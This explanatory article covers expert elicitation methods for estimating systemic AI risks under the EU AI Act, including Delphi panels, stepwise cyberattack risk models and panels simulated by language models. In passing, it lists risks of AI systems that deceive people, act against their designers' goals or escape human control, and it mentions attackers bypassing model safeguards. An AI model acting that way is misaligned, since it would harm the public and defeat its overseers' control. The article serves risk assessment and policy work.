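# Expert elicitation on the systemic risks of advanced AI and on interventions against them, and its use by regulators

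## What is expert elicitation, and why is it used for the systemic risks of AI?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually along with how unsure they are, on questions that data cannot yet settle. Regulators use it when they must make a decision about a harm that has rarely or never occurred. For example, an agency may need to know whether a new AI model will help criminals paralyse a hospital network when there are few or no past cases to study and the developer wants to release the model this quarter. A road-safety agency, by contrast, can count the deaths at a junction before it pays for traffic lights.

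If a regulator waits for cases of harm to accumulate before acting, people are hurt in the meantime. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, notes that some of the risks can materialise faster than countermeasures and that some are difficult or impossible to reverse. Acting early also has a downside, because restricting a model that would have done no harm takes it away from everyone who would have used it. Whether the regulator waits or acts, it has to rely on somebody's judgment where evidence is missing. The argument for elicitation is that several informed people, answering the same written question separately and giving their reasons, are a better source of judgment than the adviser who happens to be in the room. Elicitation adds no new data about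 the world. If nobody on a panel knows anything useful, a larger panel will not help, and a precise-looking percentage can hide the panel's lack of knowledge.

Testing AI models does not remove the need for expert judgement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that such tests measure capabilities, which are only indicators of risk. A model may solve a hard hacking exercise, but how many more attacks succeed because of the model depends on the attackers, their targets and the defences. Some harms, such as humans losing control of a model, are by definition unprecedented, so there are no past cases to count. Others, such as cyberattacks, have a long record, but AI may change them enough to make that record a poor guide. Murray and colleagues expect risk estimates to rely heavily on experts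 at first, and less as tests come to resemble the steps by which real harm happens.

### The legal meaning of systemic risk

The key terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products and systems. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are brought to market.

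Under the same article, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models are so widely used or because they cause actual or foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the marked-up copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

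This standard changes as the technology advances, since a capability at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through the number of people they reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks.

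Examples stand in the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, lower barriers to making weapons, models that copy themselves, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The Code of Practice narrows this to four "specified" systemic risks, which, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess:

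- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

Not all researchers use this list. Eight months before the Code appeared, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) took four categories from the recital for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. Only the third has a direct counterpart in the Code. Studies of "systemic risk" may therefore cover largely different harms.

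Article 3 of the Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a panel has to judge both. Because the Act gives no number for a "significant" impact, the organisers of a study have to write their own severity scale, with defined levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

### Polls, consultations, tournaments and elicitation

An opinion poll asks members of a population what they think, with questions such as "How worried are you about cyberattacks that use AI?" If 60% of a random sample answer "very", pollsters can estimate how worried the public is, and a legislator can use that estimate to judge what voters will support. The poll doesn't measure how likely the attacks are.

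In a public consultation, an authority publishes a proposal and invites comments from anyone with an interest in it. The EU drafted the Code partly in this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. On the feedback form for the first draft, available as COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), respondents stated whether they represented a model provider, a rightsholder organisation or some other stakeholder, and chose the section they wished to comment on. Consultation is a good way to find drafting errors, practical obstacles and conflicts of interest. Officials can learn very little from counting the comments for and against, because the respondents are self-selected and many have money at stake.

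The organisers of a forecasting tournament ask participants for the probabilities of observable events happening by a set date, and then score the forecasts. A typical question might be "Will a cyberattack close an EU hospital for more than a week before 31 December 2027?" The tournament produces both a forecast and a record of who forecasts well. However, its questions need outcomes that can be checked, preferably soon, so it can't score a forecast about the effect of a law that parliament never passes.

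In expert elicitation, people chosen for their knowledge answer the question a decision depends on, whether or not anyone will ever be able to check the answer. Their numbers then become inputs to a risk estimate. Because the answers often can't be scored for accuracy, trust in the result has to come from the choice of experts and the procedure. Among the ways to gather information on a risk, the Code lists expert interviews or panels separately from forecasts of general trends and from lay interviews, surveys and community consultations.

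Many AI studies combine features of expert elicitation and opinion polling. Uuk and colleagues, for example, surveyed experts, as an elicitation does, but used a poll's question format, asking 76 of them how far they agreed that various measures would reduce risks. When 70% of such a sample agree that a measure works, the figure is the share of respondents who agree. Hurried readers easily mistake it for the probability that the measure works or the amount by which it would reduce the risk.

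### Subjective probability and calibration

The numbers that experts give in an elicitation are mostly subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A dice player can say "one in six" because the die is symmetrical and anyone can roll it a thousand times, but a security expert who puts a 20% probability on a major blackout next year has no comparable record to consult. Her figure means, roughly, that she would think €20 a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if the blackout happens. Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. If she also puts 30% on a blackout in the first half of that year, she has contradicted herself, and the organisers can point this out even if they know nothing about power grids.

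Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "20%" on fifty occasions, about ten of the events should happen. If twenty-five happen, the 20% was far too low. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says "50%" every day and is perfectly calibrated. Another says "90%" on 50 days, of which 45 are rainy, and "10%" on the rest, of which 5 are rainy. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are much more useful because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, reflects this difference. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the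 second 0.09.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. To estimate the chance that a coalition government will fall within a year, a superforecaster might start with how often similar coalitions fall, say 20% of the time, then lower the estimate to 15% because the next election is far off and the partners would lose seats. This method needs a reference class of similar past cases, which is hard to identify for several of the systemic risks.

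Checking whether experts are well calibrated requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and there are none for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If a panel gives a 10% probability and the catastrophe doesn't occur, the panel may have been right, or its estimate may have been ten times too high. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that the panel averages in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their study of 272 experts, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

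### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the Delphi method in a paper of 1963. It replaces the committee meeting with repeated anonymous rounds:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone, with reasons.
2. The organisers collect the answers, remove the names, and send back a summary of the figures and the arguments.
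3. Each expert reads the summary and either keeps the earlier answer or revises it.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving.

Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to the most senior person and to the apparent majority view. Saeri and colleagues give a further reason for the rounds, which is that experts sometimes disagree only because they have read a definition differently, and exchanging reasons can clear that up while leaving real disagreement visible. The weakness is that only the written reasons can show whether experts moved toward the middle because they found a good argument or because they were tired of being outliers.

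The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure in which the experts talk to each other. Murray and colleagues used it in a two-hour online workshop to estimate the probability that a cybercrime group, already past the phishing stage of an attack on a large company, would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated this probability at 25% without a model's help. To specify the model's ability, the researchers showed the experts a task from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and told them to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve. They repeated this for five tasks, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest 330 minutes.

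The researchers split the experts into two small groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. The experts had fifteen minutes for each task. They spent seven and a half minutes reading the material and writing down a private estimate with a short rationale, five minutes looking at their peers' estimates and discussing them with a moderator, and two and a half minutes giving a revised estimate. They did not have to agree. In an IDEA exercise, participants use the discussion to resolve ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

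The combined estimates were 30–35% for the language models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve every task in Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and their estimates diverged widely. The researchers also excluded two people's answers after learning that those people had misread the question, an error that the five-minute discussions had evidently not corrected. The figures cover only one step of a six-part scenario, so they are not the probability of a successful attack. The pilot is useful for demonstrating the procedure, but it provides only weak evidence about the probabilities themselves.

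Both procedures have experts give their first answers privately because the benefit of asking several people depends on their errors being at least partly independent. Suppose n experts each make an error with mean zero and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With ten experts, this is 0.1σ² if their errors are uncorrelated but 0.55σ² if the correlation is 0.5, which is higher than the 0.5σ² for two independent experts. An opening remark by a respected professor can produce that sort of correlation. A private first round prevents this, but it doesn't remove the correlation that comes from experts having read the same papers and worked in the same few institutions.

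### Questions of fact, of cause and of value

"How likely is a successful attack in the next five years?" is a question of fact. It may be impossible to answer today, but it will have an answer, and knowledge of the subject helps in estimating it. But the question needs stated assumptions about what governments and companies will do in the meantime, since the risk depends on their actions.

A question of cause and effect compares two states of the world. Murray and colleagues' experts gave estimates of 25% without the model and 30–35% with it, so they think the model adds 5 to 10 percentage points. Questions about interventions, meaning measures to lower a risk, make the same kind of comparison, but they are harder than they look because the answer depends on how well somebody carries the measure out. Uuk and colleagues had their experts assume that each measure would be a legal requirement,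 well executed and overseen by competent regulators. That assumption makes the question clear, but an authority with few inspectors needs to know how well the measure would work with weaker oversight. Experiments can sometimes help, for instance by giving only one of two groups access to a model, but it is seldom possible to test a whole catastrophe this way.

How much risk is tolerable and who should bear the burden of reducing it are questions of value. Two virologists may agree that a model adds 1% to the chance of a serious outbreak and still disagree about releasing it, because one gives more weight to the medicines it might help discover. Their training gives them no special authority to settle that disagreement. The European Commission's Code separates these value judgments from the estimation of risk. Developers first estimate the probability and severity of each risk, and under a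 separate commitment they set criteria for what is acceptable and decide whether to proceed.

Studies often combine these questions, sometimes in a single word. Saeri and colleagues asked who is responsible for addressing each risk, and defined responsibility as a mixture of who can address it, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The first part is factual, the second is a value judgment, and the third is causal. An expert who gives governments a high rating may mean that they have the power to act, that they have a duty to act, or that nobody else will, and a regulator would respond differently to each. The severity scale can also include value judgments. If it puts a given number of deaths on the same level as a given sum of money, it weighs lives against money before any expert answers, and even a factual question about the chance of reaching that level depends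 on that judgment.

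## How are experts asked how likely and how severe a risk is?

Researchers have asked experts how likely and how severe a risk is in two ways. One is to name a whole risk, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and ask how much harm it will do over the next few years. The other is to describe one course of events that ends in harm, divide it into steps, and ask for a number at each step. The first method can cover dozens of risks at once, including some that nobody knows how to break into steps. The second takes far more work per risk, but it lets readers find the exact number they disagree with.

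### Rating whole risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks drawn from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into groups. The 24 risks range from AI that works less well for some groups of people to AI that acts against its designers' goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency.

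For each risk, experts spread 100 points, each worth one per cent of probability, over five levels of harm in the period to September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers defined these levels for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. For physical injury, "substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" means up to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than a million or a threat to humanity's existence. These thresholds influence the answers. For example, a financial loss of $100 billion or more counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

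Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 20 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, her mean severity is

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.2

and her probability of catastrophe is 20%. A colleague who gives 10 points to minor harm, 60 to substantial and 30 to severe also has a mean of 3.2, yet he rules catastrophe out. If both had deaths in mind, her answer implies at least 200,000 expected deaths and his could imply as few as 30. The mean hides this difference because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A regulator whose main worry is disaster should therefore look at the points on the top level first.

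Each expert did this twice per risk, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The first round ran in September 2025. In October and again in November, the researchers showed the experts histograms of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous reasons, and invited them to revise their own. The researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

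The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | The same with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
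| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Saeri and colleagues obtained the intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new panel at random from the members of the old one, with some people counted more than once and others left out, and measured how far the average moved. An interval of 16.9 to 26.4 therefore shows how much the average depends on who was on the panel, not the range in which the true risk lies. A panel whose members all share one mistake can produce a narrow interval around a wrong figure.

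The order of the five risks means little. Three of them have the same mean severity, and even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whereas "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. "Competitive dynamics" is a cause of harm rather than a separate harm, because developers in a race release unsafe systems. Adding up the percentages would count some disasters several times, and the researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

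Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, is less careful. One of its headlines states that 18 of the risks "carry" such a probability, which presents the experts' estimates as measurements. The summary also attributes three policy implications to the experts, including rules with enforcement and more international coordination. These may be sensible, but they are the researchers' own conclusions, because the questionnaire didn't ask which measures would work.

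Experts rated every risk as less severe with pragmatic mitigations, with mean severity falling by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The estimated probability of catastrophe from AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and the table shows larger falls for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. The probability stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and three risks in the table. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

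These falls are good evidence that experts expect some package of measures to help, but they give a regulator no reason to prefer one package over another. The scenario names no measures, because the researchers worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured a few audits and another a licensing system. The same people also answered for both scenarios, and someone who has just put 20% on catastrophe without new measures can hardly give a higher figure with them. Saeri and colleagues add that estimates for the biggest risks may have fallen furthest because experts think these risks are more tractable, because work on them has already begun, or because a high number has more room to drop.

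### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The researchers also asked the experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. They declared a consensus if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. Suppose that 100 experts answer and 65 choose 4, 15 choose 5, 12 choose 3 and 8 choose 2. The median is 4, with 92 answers within one point of it and 65 exactly on it, so there is a consensus. If 15 of the experts who chose 4 switch to 5, 92 answers are still within one point of the median but only 50 are on it, so there is no longer a consensus. The captions of the study's charts mention only the 90% condition, which is easier to meet. The researchers did not use such a rule for severity, because the experts had given whole distributions instead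 of single ratings. The experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe.

The panel gave AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. The affected stakeholders' median responsibility rating was only 2 to 3 for most risks. General-purpose AI developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) were rated 4 to 5 for responsibility. The panel also considered developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. It thought that infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, were not very vulnerable to most risks. Of 14 sectors, it rated information, national security and finance as the most exposed.

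It is normal for the people who suffer from a risk to be different from those who must control it. Airline passengers, for example, cannot inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and other dangerous industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make the responsible party take the vulnerable one into account, and they argue that AI has few comparable mechanisms. The ratings support the description of who is exposed and who is expected to act, but the panel did not answer the legal and economic question of whether existing law already gives developers enough reason to be careful.

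The experts agreed far more on extreme ratings than on middling ones. Where the median vulnerability was 5, 81% of the ratings met the consensus test, compared with 14% where the median was 3. A regulator can be fairly confident that the panel regards the public as highly exposed to most of these risks, but a "moderate" rating may reflect a split between experts who see little danger and those who see a great deal.

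How risks rank also depends on what the organisers ask. All the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth in this list but only twentieth by severity. The two rankings also come from different groups, because only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity.

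Whole-risk ratings can help an authority with ten analysts and 24 risks decide where to look first, and the written reasons can help it understand what worries people. The ratings are much less useful for deciding what to do next. If two experts both put 20% on catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, one may be thinking of an engineered pandemic and the other of the collapse of several countries' power grids, and the measures against those have almost nothing in common.

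### Breaking a risk into steps

A risk model describes how a harm comes about as a chain of steps, each with a quantity or probability to estimate. In the scenario used by Murray and colleagues for their pilot workshop, a cybercrime group sends carefully targeted phishing messages to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gains access, installs malware, moves through the company's systems, and steals data or money or collects a ransom. The model has six components:

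1. the number of groups that would carry out such an attack
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the probability that an attempt gains access
4. the probability that the group then develops and deploys working malware
5. the probability that it then achieves its objectives
6. the economic damage from each successful attack

Multiplying the six gives the expected loss per year. In an invented example, ten groups make 20 attempts each, for a total of 200. One in ten attempts gains access, which leaves 20. A quarter of those succeed with their malware, which leaves 5, and a fifth of these achieve their objectives, which leaves 1. At $5 million per success, the expected loss is $5 million a year. If a language model raises the malware probability from 0.25 to 0.35, 7 attempts succeed with their malware instead of 5, 1.4 achieve their objectives instead of 1, and the expected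 loss rises to $7 million a year.

If the model changes nothing else, the expected loss from this kind of attack rises by 40% whatever the other five numbers are, so an authority can state the increase without knowing how many criminal groups there are. That is a big assumption, because a tool that writes malware may also save the groups time. If each group now makes 30 attempts instead of 20, the expected loss is $10.5 million.

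Each probability has to be conditional on success at the step before. If the organisers forget to tell the experts this, the product can be badly wrong even when every expert is well informed. For example, if half of all companies have weak defences, with a 0.4 probability of success at each of the three steps, and the other half have strong defences, with a probability of 0.1 at each step, the average success rate at each step is 0.25, and 0.25³ is 1.56%. The true rate of success at all three steps is the average of 0.4³ and 0.1³, or 3.25%, which is about twice as high. It is higher because an attacker who has got past the first step is probably inside a weakly defended company, where the next step is easier too.

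Murray and colleagues asked their experts only about the malware step. The experts had to assume that the attackers had full use of the language model's abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by obtaining a copy of it, so their estimates don't reflect any protection from the developer's safeguards. An authority that wants to judge the product as sold also needs an estimate of how likely criminals are to gain access to those abilities.

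The individual answers are more revealing than the pilot's combined ranges. These are the final estimates that the researchers published, to be read against the baseline of 25%. For the harder tasks, only five people's answers remain:

| Hardest task the model can solve, by time of the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
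| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

For the hardest task, no one on the panel gave a figure between 38% and 70%, so the average of about 58% matches nobody's estimate. In the invented example, the yearly loss would be about $14 million based on Group A's answers and $7.6 million based on Group B's.

The written reasons explain the split. Members of Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model able to solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Members of Group B thought that hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. It is less clear how the split arose. Before any discussion, the private estimates for the easiest task were close together,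 except for one of 75%, which its author soon cut to 30%. By the next task, the groups' estimates had diverged. The harder tasks may have revealed a disagreement that existed from the start, or discussion may have led each group to a shared view. There were too few participants to tell which.

I would still count the disagreement among the pilot's most useful results.

It turns a vague argument about AI and crime into the question of whether skill at hacking exercises carries over to real attacks, which someone could investigate. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more of these exercises won't answer that question. They recommend uplift studies, which directly measure how much better people perform a realistic task with a model's help than without it.

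### How errors grow along the chain

Multiplication makes a risk model easy to follow, but it also magnifies mistakes. If each of the six numbers in the invented example is 30% too high, the result is too high by a factor of 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, so a true loss of $5 million looks like $24 million.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of the six numbers is typically off by a factor of two, is as likely to be too high as too low, and has an error independent of the others, their product is typically off by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. The factor rises to about 24 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 (measured on a logarithmic scale), and to 64 if all six errors go the same way. Correlation is a real danger because an expert who is too alarmed about AI at one step will probably be too alarmed at the next.

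*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes carrying experts' uncertainty through the calculation. Experts give a most likely value for each number and a range around it. A computer then draws a random value for every number from the experts' distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation). The output is a spread of possible losses. An analyst could then say, for example, that if a model has a certain test score, there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. A regulator could compare this estimate with a fixed limit. American aviation rules already set such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

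The simulation reflects only the uncertainty that experts report. If their ranges are too narrow, the output will be too narrow as well, and if the model omits a route to harm, more sampling will not add it. The method's designers intend it for the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice, and they do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Yet inequality and unemployment was one of the five risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel still estimated at above 10% even with mitigations. For such risks, regulators may have nothing better than whole-risk ratings for some time.

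### Nine cyberattack models and a human panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive trial of the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first estimated the risk in each model without useful AI, using case studies, law-enforcement data and reports by security firms. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had access to AI of a given ability, defined by tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a test built on 40 real software vulnerabilities.

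Nine human experts worked through one of the models, which describes a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The model has ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers would be 50 estimates per person. To save effort, the researchers skipped any factor whose probability was already 85% or more without AI. For each estimate, they asked for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a written reason. The experts answered alone, discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

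The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement over quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Mistakes about quantities also affect the total most, because a tenfold error in the number of attackers produces a tenfold error in the expected loss.

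The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as might be expected if they knew that equally informed colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were apparently as confident as everyone else. This check tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Some answers also suggested fatigue or inattention. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

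### Panels simulated by language models

Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts, because nine models with about ten factors each need more answers than busy specialists will give. They wrote descriptions of five fictional cybersecurity specialists and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

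That difference compounds when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each 54% lower, their product is a tenth as large. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and they sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

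Only simulated panels estimated the effect of AI in the other eight models, with one human expert reviewing the values for implausible answers. The results suggested that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. For state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but the researchers found a second cause in the arithmetic. For quantities, they calculated the mean as

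(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the fitted curve. Suppose that the baseline is most likely 10 attacks, with ends at 5 and 100. The mean is about 24. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but puts the ends at 8 and 16, the mean drops to 12. The expert thinks that attacks have become more common, and the model reports half as many. The simulated ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges in just this way.

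The researchers also compared how much each factor contributed to the change in risk, using the logarithms of the increases because the factors multiply. In the earlier invented example, attempts rise from 20 to 30 and the malware probability rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so the extra attempts account for 55% of the change and the better malware for 45%. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. Such a breakdown could help a security agency decide whether to spend its money on blocking more attacks or on limiting the damage from each one. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the faults in the simulated answers are a good reason to follow that advice.

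Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and used language models for every role, including the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and an authority can rarely call the experts back when the evidence changes. It can rerun a simulated panel the same afternoon. It is hard to tell whether the panel's answers are accurate, though, because nobody can look up the true probability that a given attack succeeds.

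Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested the panels on a related question with known answers. For each of three cybersecurity tests, they withheld one AI system's score and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Llama-4 Maverick, one of the three open models they tested, did clearly worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74.

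They also removed information to see whether the estimates got worse, as they should if the panel was using the evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was −0.22 when the panel saw only anonymous numbers, and 0.97 when it knew the names of both the test and the AI systems. Most of the gain came from the names of the AI systems, and a description of the test added little. The panel was clearly drawing on knowledge of which systems are strong, but being able to rank AI systems is weak evidence of being able to estimate how often criminals succeed.

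The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. The five experts are also not independent, because one language model simulates them all. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the panel's average error is 0.92σ², where σ² is the variance of a single expert's error, so averaging five answers is hardly better than asking once.

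To compare simulated panels with human ones, Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat the malware workshop, the ransomware study and an older study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and on projections into the distant future, where the human experts were also least certain. This agreement is encouraging but is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from the same literature that specialists read and may share their mistakes.

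In the ransomware study, the simulated answers to one question differed systematically from the human ones. The written reasons showed that the question did not make clear which earlier events the experts should take as given. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, the estimates became consistent. An authority could use simulated panels in this way before it recruits any experts, to find ambiguous questions while they are still easy to fix.

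## How are experts asked which interventions would work?

A regulator that knows which risks experts fear most still has to decide which rules to write. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts about the effects and costs of particular measures, but they point out that this information could change the priorities. A catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce may call for restrictions on deployment, while a moderate risk with an easy fix may deserve attention first.

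Researchers who ask about interventions mostly use rating scales, asking experts how strongly they agree that a measure would help. Some instead ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else, such as a capability or a law, is in place. An expert can rate dozens of measures in one sitting. Conditional forecasts take more thought per measure, but they produce an estimate of how much the risk would fall.

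### How 37 measures became 27

The main rating study is the survey that Uuk and colleagues published in November 2024. They reviewed the literature and used their own judgment to pick 37 measures with a plausible link to systemic risk, such as those that experts had recommended for similar risks or that some companies had already adopted. In June 2024, 15 people attending a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California rated how effective each measure was likely to be over the next five years. No measure received a rating of "extremely effective" from a majority of participants. They gave the highest ratings to red lines that trigger a halt in development, more staff for safety work, risk assessments before deployment, third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

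The researchers then revised the list to 27 measures. A comparison of the two versions shows that they merged nine measures into three, dropped six and added two. The merging matters because two of the five lowest-rated measures at the conference became part of one of the study's eight priority measures. These two were ethics reviews and "dual control", under which at least two people must make each critical decision. One participant thought that recent events at OpenAI showed how ineffective ethics reviews can be. The final survey grouped the two measures with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams under "risk-focused governance structures".

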